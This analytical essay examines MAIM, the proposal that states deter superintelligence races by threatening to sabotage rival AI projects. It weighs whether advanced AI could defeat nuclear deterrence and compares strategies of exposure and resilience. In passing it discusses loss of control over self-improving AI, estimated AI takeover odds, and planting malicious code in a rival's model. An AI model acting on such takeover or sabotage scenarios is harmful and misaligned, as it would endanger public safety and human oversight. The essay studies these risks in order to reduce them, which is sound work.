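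The distinction matters because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down, and that China can partly tell, attacking with probability 0.8 if the United States would back down and 0.3 if it would fight. The overall chance of an attack is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. But China now attacks mostly when the attack will work, so the United States backs down in 80% of the cases where China attacks. The product rises to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. Without information about how the three premises were connected, the same three percentages would be compatible with any overall probability from 0 to 60%.

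Delaney's 25% is the chance that a Chinese attack slows AI development by at least six months and that the United States also backs down. He presents it as the chance of the slowdown alone. But he defines the attack as one that causes a delay of that length, so his own figures put the chance of the delay at 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

Neither number clearly includes the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues most want, in which the United States expects sabotage, so it never makes its bid and is never attacked. Delaney recognises that Washington might choose not to race for this reason, but his premises describe an attack and the response to it. They are better suited to estimating whether sabotage would work than whether the threat alone would deter a race.

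The severity of the attack also makes a large difference. For low-level sabotage, a reader who commented on Delaney's essay estimated the probabilities of the three premises at 90%, 95% and 70%, which gives a combined probability of about 60%. The same reader put the chance that China would resort to direct strikes at about 20%.

Delaney's 70% for Chinese fears is partly a forecast, since he expects the Chinese government to become much more aware of advanced AI. He notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies can also report what an American laboratory is doing more easily than they can predict where its work will lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.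 Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless research, but they consider war much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. China's fears may therefore depend more on what it can see happening in American laboratories than on theories about superintelligence.

### How things stand, and how they should be

MAIM is both a description and a recommendation. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that states will use threats and sabotage to stop each other from racing to superintelligence. Normative MAIM is the claim that this is the safest realistic course and that governments should support it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurred the two. A commenter who defended the paper below their essay conceded that the paper could have been clearer. In the commenter's version, the descriptive claim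 is that states can cripple rival projects and have reasons to do so, and the normative claim is that states should keep those projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers, but events since then make that hard to accept. They consider an intelligence recursion the clearest example of what states should deter, yet American companies are openly working towards one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on AI-led research. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the American government's main AI agency, expects AI to start automating AI research and greatly speed up progress within a year or two (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

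A defender of MAIM could answer that the threats will become serious only when a recursion is close, or that some sabotage has already happened in secret. Both are possible, but if the threat has not yet changed what the leading companies do, descriptive MAIM is a forecast rather than an account of the present.

Someone could accept the forecast and still think MAIM a bad idea. Delaney compares three scenarios: MAIM escalates to a nuclear war, it leads to a joint slowdown, or China never attacks and the United States races ahead alone. Which of these someone prefers depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help people keep control of AI, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States.

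An example with partly invented numbers shows how these judgements interact. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Suppose a slowdown raised the chance of keeping control from 50% to 70%, and someone valued a shared future at 80% of an American-led one. A peaceful slowdown would then be worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, compared with 0.5 for an American race. If a nuclear war is given a value of zero, MAIM is the better choice only if its chance of causing one is below about 11%. Someone who thought a slowdown would help more, or that racing also carried a risk of nuclear war, would accept a higher chance.

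Barnett and Scher rate a world run on threats of sabotage as having a high risk of war and a middling risk of losing control of AI. They rate both risks as high for an American race and low for an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and Barnett and Scher favour a halt. If governments can agree to a halt without first threatening each other, MAIM's extra risk of war is hard to justify. But Hendrycks and Khoja think the threats are what would bring governments to agree.

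Supporters of MAIM would leave American projects somewhat exposed to foreign spies and hackers, while people who want the United States to race would disperse its computing, protect its data centres and promise severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both camps could support research on verification and on keeping AI under control.

### Whether a small lead grows

China has much less reason to attack if it can always stay close behind the United States, and Wildeford and Delaney argued in April 2025 that it might be able to. American and Chinese AI had been advancing fairly steadily, with China only about six months behind, and perhaps no sudden jump would open a wide gap. China could also steal the weights of the best American models. Even if it fell behind, its nuclear forces might protect it.

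Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. According to the comment defending the original paper, the danger to a state comes from the gap in capability, and the same gap in time can mean a much larger gap in capability once progress speeds up.

Suppose a recursion makes research ten times faster, a figure Hendrycks and colleagues use as a cautious example, and one country starts its recursion three months before another. In those three months, the leader does research that would have taken 30 months at the old speed. When the follower starts its own recursion, it is still three months behind on the calendar but 30 months behind in capability. If both then advance at the same speed, the capability gap stays the same. It shrinks if the leader runs out of easy improvements or has to wait for new chips and experiments, and grows if the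 follower has fewer chips and therefore does less research.

How much a recursion would speed up research is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that even brilliant ideas take time to turn into products and weapons, but also think that the early stages of AI speeding up its own development may already be visible in the role of AI programmers. Wildeford and Delaney relied on the steady progress of 2022 to 2025, which is weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research.

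Theft is a better reason for doubt. A follower that steals the leader's newest model catches up temporarily and can use the model to run its own recursion. To stay level, though, it needs enough chips to run the model on a similar scale. China has fewer chips than the United States, so it might have to keep stealing newer models, while the leader would have strong reason to prevent further thefts.

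The commenter, like the original paper, counted theft as a maiming attack, but theft and sabotage affect the race differently. If China sabotages an American project, the approach to superintelligence may slow, whereas if it steals the model and continues the work, two countries are close to superintelligence instead of one, and either could lose control.

Poor security makes both sabotage and theft easier. MAIM depends on foreign agencies being able to get inside AI projects, and an agency that can corrupt a model can often copy it too. A government with that access might reasonably choose theft, which helps its own programme and is less likely to start a war. It has more reason to choose sabotage if it has too few chips to use a stolen model, as Russia might, or if it fears that nobody could control the finished system.

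MAIM works best if a recursion is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to respond. If it took only days or weeks, China might not notice in time to respond, and if it took many years, China could probably keep up. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney thinks that pace would probably give China time to notice and act.

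## Could advanced AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Even rapid self-improvement by a rival's AI would be less frightening to a country whose nuclear weapons still protected it. If China lost the AI race but could still destroy American cities, it would lose influence and perhaps some wars abroad, though the United States could not safely invade it. China would have much less reason to risk a war by attacking American data centres. If American AI could disarm China, defeat might be permanent, and China's motive to attack first would be strongest.

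Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who builds AGI first. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that it will survive, and that fear of a rival's AGI is therefore a poor reason for preventive attacks. His essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

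### The claim that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sneak in and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought a lead of a couple of years would be enough, or even a few months if AI improved very quickly.

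His main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years crushed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. But an army can win without destroying every enemy tank, while a state that leaves even a few of its enemy's nuclear weapons intact may lose several cities.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI took over most of the engineering and paperwork, only the leading country's costs would fall. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by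 the mid-2030s.

At Pimpale's illustrative prices, a tenfold cost reduction would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. His example of a reversal in the cost advantage has an interceptor costing $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve by automating office work. At the two rocket companies he examines, research, development and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so eliminating them entirely would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale points out that a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Savings on that scale seem less likely for engines and airframes.

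### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar almost completely, and sounds that travel far through it arrive distorted and mixed with other noise. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might help find them. It might combine sonar with magnetic sensors, which respond to steel hulls, and with satellite radar, which might pick up a submarine's faint wake. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. But the search would cover tens of millions of square miles, most of these drones cannot stay out for long, and the other side could jam signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at once, because a single one may carry up to 200 warheads.

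Pimpale would use large numbers of radar satellites, together with satellites whose lasers could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, is much more sceptical. He examined space-based sensors, quantum sensors and advanced acoustics, and found real help only in using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. Even there he expects gradual improvement, and he considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. If he is right about satellites, making them cheap enough to launch in large numbers will not help. Stefanick (2025) also expects the protection of submarines to improve faster than the threats to them. However, Asia Times reports a forecast by an analyst named Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s.

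Forecasts measured in decades depend on how fast research goes. In a thought experiment from an OpenAI paper, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Twenty years of ordinary progress would then take two, and the last of America's new Columbia-class submarines would be out of date before its first deployment. Trials at sea would probably not go ten times faster, but Sanchez's reassurance is weaker if AI does most of the research.

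Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, seem easier for AI to find. American intelligence agencies probably collect more satellite images than their analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training. AI could shrink the area where a launcher might be hiding, and the attacker could then bombard that area with nuclear warheads. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as putting netting over roads, building decoy trucks or, in a crisis, shooting down satellites.

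Surprise would make a disarming strike easier. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of submarines at sea. The attacker would have few moving targets to find if it could build its satellites and interceptors without frightening the other side into dispersing its forces.

### Stopping missiles and orders

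Warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and a missile defence has less than half an hour to track them, pick them out from decoys and hit them. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit, and imagines adding about 100,000 more in orbit. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data that rivals have good reason to hide or falsify.

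A shield also takes time to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the American government's estimate that Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, will take three years, and notes that a rival could use those years to add warheads or sabotage the project. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into a country as traffickers do drugs.

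An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to defeat such a system, and also the hardest to assess. Governments can keep the most important equipment off outside networks. Hackers would probably need prolonged access and could not rehearse on the real network. If the victim noticed them, it might think a nuclear attack was coming. Even a hack that only delayed retaliation could matter. According to Pimpale, submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a counterattack.

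Killing a country's leaders might not prevent nuclear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI-guided drones could assassinate a president and cause a dangerous pause, but governments can arrange for retaliation even if their leaders are dead. A British missile submarine carries a letter of last resort from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

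### Nine warheads out of 300

Suppose a country has 300 warheads and a first strike destroys 97% of them. The number left is

300 × (1 − 0.97) = 9.

Nine warheads could destroy nine cities. The attacker would have to destroy more than 99.67% of the arsenal to leave fewer than one warhead on average.

The average can also be misleading, because each submarine carries many warheads. If the 300 were divided equally among five submarines, and the attacker had an independent 97% chance of sinking each one, the average number left would still be nine. But there would be an 86% chance that none survived and a 14% chance that at least 60 did.

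Missile defence might stop the nine warheads. If each were on its own missile, with no decoys, and the interceptors' misses were independent, firing all 44 US interceptors would leave about a 17% chance that at least one warhead got through. If each missile also released four convincing decoys, the defence would have roughly one interceptor for each object, and about four warheads would get through. Against all 300 missiles, the same defence would stop only about 24, so a modest defence mainly helps a state that strikes first.

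Strategists disagree about how much such partial success matters. Winter-Levy says that most academics think it changes little, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. The opposing view, damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think the ability to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. On this view, AI could strengthen a government's bargaining position long before it made a perfect first strike possible.

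It is still hard to imagine a leader firing hundreds of nuclear weapons on the basis of an AI's assessment. Fearon stresses that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test as a whole, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the odds of success. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Pimpale replies that more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which might make an attack easier to contemplate. The lower death toll would weaken the moral objection, but it would not make the attack more certain to work.

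The evidence so far favours Fearon over Aschenbrenner, at least if the threatened country has time to adapt. The danger is greater when AI improves faster than a country can protect its forces. Some improvements would also be hard to notice. Winter-Levy points out that a rival could see thousands of new interceptors, but might see little sign that an AI had become much better at analysing intelligence the United States already had.

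### What a frightened state might do

A government might prepare for a disarming strike that its rival could never carry out. Karl Mueller, in his essay for RAND and Perry World House, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage fears that a state that thought its deterrent was about to fail could feel compelled to attack, and that rapid progress would leave little time for diplomacy. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which nobody knows how advanced anyone else's AI is, and thinks faster progress could be safer if rivals could see it. For nuclear forces, seeing the progress would not be enough, because a country that watched its rival pull ahead in a few months might have no time to build new submarines.

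Such a country could give more commanders the authority to launch, as Eisenhower did, but each addition raises the risk of an unauthorised launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with launch authority has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of using it wrongly. The risk over 50 years is then about 0.5% with one person and 9.5% with twenty. Commanders who cut radio contact so that an AI could not track them would also be harder to correct if they misread events.

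Automatic retaliation would remove the need for a surviving commander. Goldstein and Salib describe a system that launches unless someone sends it a coded signal at regular intervals, so a broken radio link or a lost code could start a nuclear war. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based response system because new weapons leave so little time to react. But *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that very few scholars want to automate nuclear use.

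Automation is tempting partly because an opponent cannot expect a machine to lose its nerve. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Their *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) also discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But people can also prevent a war by hesitating. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials on both sides avoided.

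AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would never let AI make a decision as important as launching nuclear weapons. In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not have that authority. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, when it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. A government facing a much more capable AI might make the same choice.

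A state could also plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors detected an attack. The missiles would leave before the enemy's arrived, but a false alarm could then cause a war. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning, and hypersonic weapons could reduce that to less than ten. *Against racing to AGI* adds that fear of losing nuclear forces would push governments to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously.

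More warheads would make a first strike harder, but each new base needs crews, transport and guards, and is another place where something can go wrong. The rival may also suspect that the new missiles are meant for a first strike and put its forces on higher alert, which makes a mistake during a false alarm more likely.

Pimpale mentions another option, sabotaging the leader's AI projects. A country that could not afford enough new silos might find this cheaper, as long as it acted before the leader finished training. Fear for a nuclear arsenal could therefore hasten the kind of attack that MAIM envisages.

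### Winning every war except the last

AI might make one country far stronger in conventional warfare while leaving every nuclear power able to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib think that country could then win proxy wars, in which major powers fight through others, almost at will. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the war did not threaten the United States enough to make a threat of nuclear retaliation credible. If the United States lost the AI race, it could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

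When nuclear weapons make total war too dangerous, states may feel freer to fight smaller wars. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Countries without nuclear weapons would be in the worst position, especially if they doubted that an ally would risk its own cities to defend them.

Fearon is less sure that AI would make conquest easy. Better surveillance and targeting may help defenders more, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. He also compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by much richer countries.

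How much a government would fear this outcome depends on what it considers vital. Losing influence in a distant region might not justify a serious attack on a rival's AI, but China might think that permanently losing any chance to take Taiwan would. It would then have a reason to slow American AI even if it felt sure that nobody could invade China. Since its survival would not be at stake, covert sabotage would make more sense than missile strikes that could start a nuclear war.

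## What would count as a second strike in AI

A state that sabotages a rival's AI must consider how the rival could retaliate. Between nuclear powers, the threat of retaliation keeps the peace because each side's weapons would survive a first strike. Under MAIM, the AI projects are vulnerable, and the attacker strikes before it has been harmed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction. In his account, nuclear peace depended on neither superpower being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy.

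Whether he is right depends on which act is the first strike. If it is the sabotage, a second strike is whatever the victim can still do to the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war, which makes sabotage a form of self-defence. On this view, the superintelligence is the first strike, and rivals have to prevent it because they may be unable to retaliate afterwards.

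*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast in a formula. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *I* the cost of the attempt and *D* the destruction that follows if the enemy can still retaliate. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize must be worth about 12 when π is 0.9, and 910 when π is 0.1. Well-protected weapons keep π low, so hardly any prize is large enough. In this model, nothing similar deters a state from racing for AGI, because the winner dominates the loser completely. Holding back doesn't make a state safer, since its rival may go ahead anyway. But this result requires AGI to defeat everything, including nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still work, the loser of the race keeps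 a second strike, at least against an invasion.

### Comparing the two kinds of threat

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. The red line was clear, the victim could see an attack coming and tell who had launched it, its weapons would survive the attack, its retaliation would get through, the weapons were unlikely to escape their owners' control, and everybody understood all this. They think MAIM lacks four of these (a clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and may lack the other three.

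A nuclear power responds to a launch, which is a single, unmistakable event, whereas the trigger for sabotaging a rival's AI is a stage of research. Governments also currently regard training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the trigger and expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes.

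The timing differs even more, because doubt is a reason to wait under mutual assured destruction but a reason to act early under MAIM. A country that trusts its missile submarines can wait when a warning is doubtful, since it could still retaliate the next day. A saboteur who waits for proof may lose the chance because, as Mazarr notes, a rival that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block the attack.

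A nuclear power also has to know whom to retaliate against. Wildeford and Delaney worry that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications, so that nobody could trace an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that anonymous sabotage can still discourage a bid for dominance. This works for the saboteur, but anonymity also protects the saboteur from punishment, which weakens any second strike the victim has. The victim may even retaliate against the wrong country, since both China and Russia would have reasons to sabotage an American project.

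The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter even if only a few warheads would survive, since those few could destroy several cities. Sabotage has to succeed almost completely, because a rival's AI project that survives may still reach superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone can count on sabotage working that well.

A country that has lost several data centres still has its army, its economy and all its nuclear weapons. It therefore has far more to retaliate with than a country that has absorbed a nuclear first strike, and far more left to lose if the conflict grows.

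Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with mutual assured destruction unhelpful, because MAIM rests on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They add that mutual assured destruction succeeded even though several of its assumptions held only imperfectly, and that MAIM only has to last for some years. An arrangement can tolerate more yearly risk if it is needed for less time. With a 1% chance of collapse each year, it has about a 10% chance of collapsing within ten years and a 55% chance within eighty.

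The saboteur may not need a second strike, as the reply argues, but MAIM also requires that the victim not have one it would use. Between nuclear powers, the threat of retaliation keeps the peace by deterring a first strike, but under MAIM a dependable threat of retaliation would deter the sabotage that is supposed to keep the peace. A state with a good second strike could therefore bid for dominance more safely.

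### Candidates for a second strike

Dispersed computing is the nearest equivalent to hiding missiles at sea. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests keeping spare capacity, some of it in allied countries, and avoiding any single point of failure. If a developer spread its chips evenly over 20 sites and could move its work between them, losing one site would reduce its computing power by 5%. But the attacker chooses where to strike, and Mueller warns that protecting most of a system may achieve little if a weak point remains. All 20 sites might depend on the same chip supplier.

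Delaney mentions a cruder method, a nuclear explosion high above the country. Its electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics over a huge area and set AI development back by years. A government that did this would risk nuclear retaliation, so dispersal at least forces an attacker towards the top of the escalation ladder.

Stored copies of the weights are cheaper and can survive almost anything, but they need chips to run on, and their owner has to trust them. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, and that the United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work. Making the claim would take almost no effort. A copy stored offline before the supposed tampering would be safer but older.

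Dispersal and backups limit the damage from an attack but don't punish the attacker. Hitting the attacker's own data centres in return would literally be a second strike, and threatening to do so is more believable than threatening war because the response is proportionate to the attack. The threat works badly against a state with little to lose, which Mueller compares to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook to take a queen. Russia has few advanced data centres and would hardly suffer from the exchange. Even China might accept it. If the United States led by three months and each side's attack delayed the other by six, the United States would still lead by three months, but both countries would reach superintelligence six months later, and China may have wanted only that delay.

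The means of retaliation also have to survive. Hackers depend on access gained in advance, which the other side may close before attacking. Unlike missiles, hackers who rely on AI are also disarmed if the first strike destroys the data centres it runs in.

An attack on data centres would leave a major power's conventional and nuclear forces intact. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, in which the government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese arsenals may strongly discourage large-scale attacks, since crippling the American AI industry would take more than a few small attacks. Mazarr puts the number of targets in the hundreds, and thinks neither country could hit them all on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

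It is hard to imagine a government starting a nuclear war over a spoiled training run, and neither side can be sure in advance how severe an attack would have to be to provoke one. According to Mueller, one way to make a threat of retaliation more believable is to put likely targets near civilians, so that a strike on them would be more likely to escalate. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, instead recommends building large data centres in remote places.

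Nothing on this list fully replaces a missile submarine, which can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Combining backups with armed forces comes close for large attacks, because the backups could keep the programme going while the armed forces retaliated. Against quiet sabotage, a state might have only the backups.

### To strike or to wait

A programme that can survive an attack may remove the reason to strike first, even if the attacker goes unpunished. In the following example, which uses invented payoffs, two states each decide whether to strike without knowing what the other will do.

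| A state's choice | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, when AI projects are exposed | 10 | −10 |
| Strike, when AI projects are exposed | 6 | −5 |
| Wait, when AI projects can survive | 10 | −2 |
| Strike, when AI projects can survive | 1 | −5 |

Take the exposed projects first. A state that thinks its rival will strike with probability *p* can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p* from waiting, and 6(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 6 − 11*p* from striking. Striking is better when 6 − 11*p* > 10 − 20*p*, which means

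*p* > 4/9.

Both states prefer peace to a successful attack, so neither has a reason to strike a rival it trusts. But a state will strike first if it fears an attack enough. When *p*, the probability that the rival strikes, is 0.3, waiting is worth 4 and striking 2.7. When *p* is 0.6, waiting is worth −2 and striking −0.6, so a state that never wanted a conflict starts one to reduce its expected loss.

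If AI projects can survive an attack, a state gains only 1 by striking an unprepared rival and loses only 2 if it waits and its rival strikes. Waiting is then worth 10 − 12*p* and striking 1 − 6*p*. The difference, 9 − 6*p*, is positive for any probability from 0 to 1, so even a state that is certain of an attack does better to wait. The payoff for mutual attacks stays at −5 because most of that loss presumably comes from the war they start. If better protection raised the payoff to −1, a state would still do better to wait unless it was more than 90% sure that its rival would strike.

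Reducing the loss from being struck has a larger effect than reducing the reward for striking. If a state that waits stands to lose 2 instead of 10, waiting is always better, even when a successful strike still yields 6. If only the reward falls, from 6 to 1, the threshold rises from 4/9 to 9/14, or about 64%. A state can therefore reduce its own fear by protecting its projects. Its rival also has less to fear when it sees that the state has no reason to strike.

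All this holds only while peace is worth more than a successful attack. If a well-protected state felt so safe from retaliation that it valued a successful strike at 12, it would attack even a rival it trusted. Missile defences raised this worry during the Cold War. A state that expected to lose the race might value peace at much less than 10. If it valued peace at 5, it would strike an exposed rival to gain 6, even if it was sure the rival would wait, but it would not strike a protected one.

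The example also treats every attack as an open break with the rival. But a saboteur who expects to go undetected can hope to damage the rival and still keep the benefits of peace. Mueller points out that denial works poorly when an attacker has little to lose by trying, even if the attack will probably fail, and this is true of some attacks on AI. Making projects survivable is therefore better at preventing missile strikes than hacking.

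Dangers that both sides share could make restraint more attractive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a series of game models to include misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other actors, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Exposure or resilience

The MAIM proposal would leave AI projects exposed, under an agreement modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardened its projects anyway and dismissed demands for transparency and talks, its rivals would have ample confirmation that its intentions were belligerent. They expect a secretive, heavily hardened race to cause panic and uncontrolled escalation.

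The treaty is an awkward model for this. It exposed cities but did nothing to expose weapons such as submarines. A large data centre resembles a city because it is valuable and hard to move. If it is being used to build a superintelligence, it also resembles the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which Wohlstetter criticised for being both dangerous and exposed. The superpowers could also check compliance by satellite. Satellites could reveal a bunker protecting a data centre, but not improvements to its computer security.

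*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026) at the research organisation RAND, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Their strategy would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the weapons that rivals build with AI. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. Countering weapons matters as much as resilience, because a country that could cope with its rival's AI-enabled weapons would have less reason to attack the laboratories behind them.

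*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of AGI Rideout, lists hardening, spare capacity and dispersal among Rideout's measures, along with new agencies to speed up countermeasures and monitor foreign AI. The reviewer objects that Beijing could mistake these measures for preparation to seize a monopoly. The review contains no evidence about Chinese thinking, but Hendrycks and Khoja are themselves suspicious of hardening, which suggests that the mistake would be easy to make. The reviewer also argues that resilience might only postpone defeat if a rival's AI improved itself faster than anyone could adapt.

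Mueller partly answers the first objection in the earlier essay, arguing that most measures that protect an AI industry add little offensive power compared with the tools of conventional war, so they should alarm a rival less. This is convincing for data centres that serve ordinary customers, but less so for a project that the rival fears because of what it might produce.

Mazarr, also at RAND, calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and Washington would support the promise with transparency and restraint in using its new capabilities. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and prepare its AI industry and wider society to withstand attacks, accidents and misuse. It would keep many different ways to retaliate, so that no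 attacker could expect to go unpunished.

Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country the chance to dominate. If he is right, there is little to pre-empt and the promise is easy to keep. If recursive self-improvement produced a sudden leap, the promise would matter most and be hardest to keep. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change how governments behave. He also wants to hide parts of the AI industry from attackers, which is hard to combine with transparency.

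Hardening can serve a much more aggressive plan. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States hardens its projects, obscures its progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but they do not find it obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would also keep a decisive American victory possible. Chinese analysts studying satellite pictures might see much the same construction under this plan as under AGI Rideout.

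### Protecting some things and exposing others

A government is deterred from bidding for dominance if rivals can disable its AI project, but rivals gain nothing by striking a project that would survive. Both effects depend on how likely an attack is to disable the project, so it is hard to have both. As Mueller puts it, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." If a government values dominance at twenty times the cost of attempting it, and hardening cuts the chance that rivals will stop it to 50%, the expected value of the attempt is ten times its cost.

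The superpowers protected their nuclear weapons but left their cities exposed. States might divide their AI in a similar way. They could protect stored weights and the scattered computers that run existing models for hospitals, banks and armed forces, while leaving exposed the few enormous sites needed for recursive self-improvement or the largest training runs. An attack would then stop a rush to build superintelligence but take away little of what the victim already had. The arrangement would need inspectors, because chips that run a bank's software can be switched to AI research. It would break down if developers learned to train the best models across many small sites.

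The right amount of exposure also depends on the size of the lead. If the leader is three months ahead and an attack would set it back three months, the follower can erase the lead but not move ahead. If an attack would set the leader back twelve months, the follower would end up nine months ahead, and it might strike even a leader that had no plan to dominate anyone. The leader would also be tempted to attack, since setting the follower back by three or twelve months would extend its lead to six or fifteen, but it would have to worry about retaliation.

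Barnett and Scher think that governments could adjust such a balance by improving both their view of each other's projects and their ability to sabotage them. Mueller is more doubtful. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mainly to private companies, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult even if Washington wanted to. Cities remained exposed to nuclear missiles largely because missile defence is physically hard, so neither superpower had to keep choosing to stay vulnerable.

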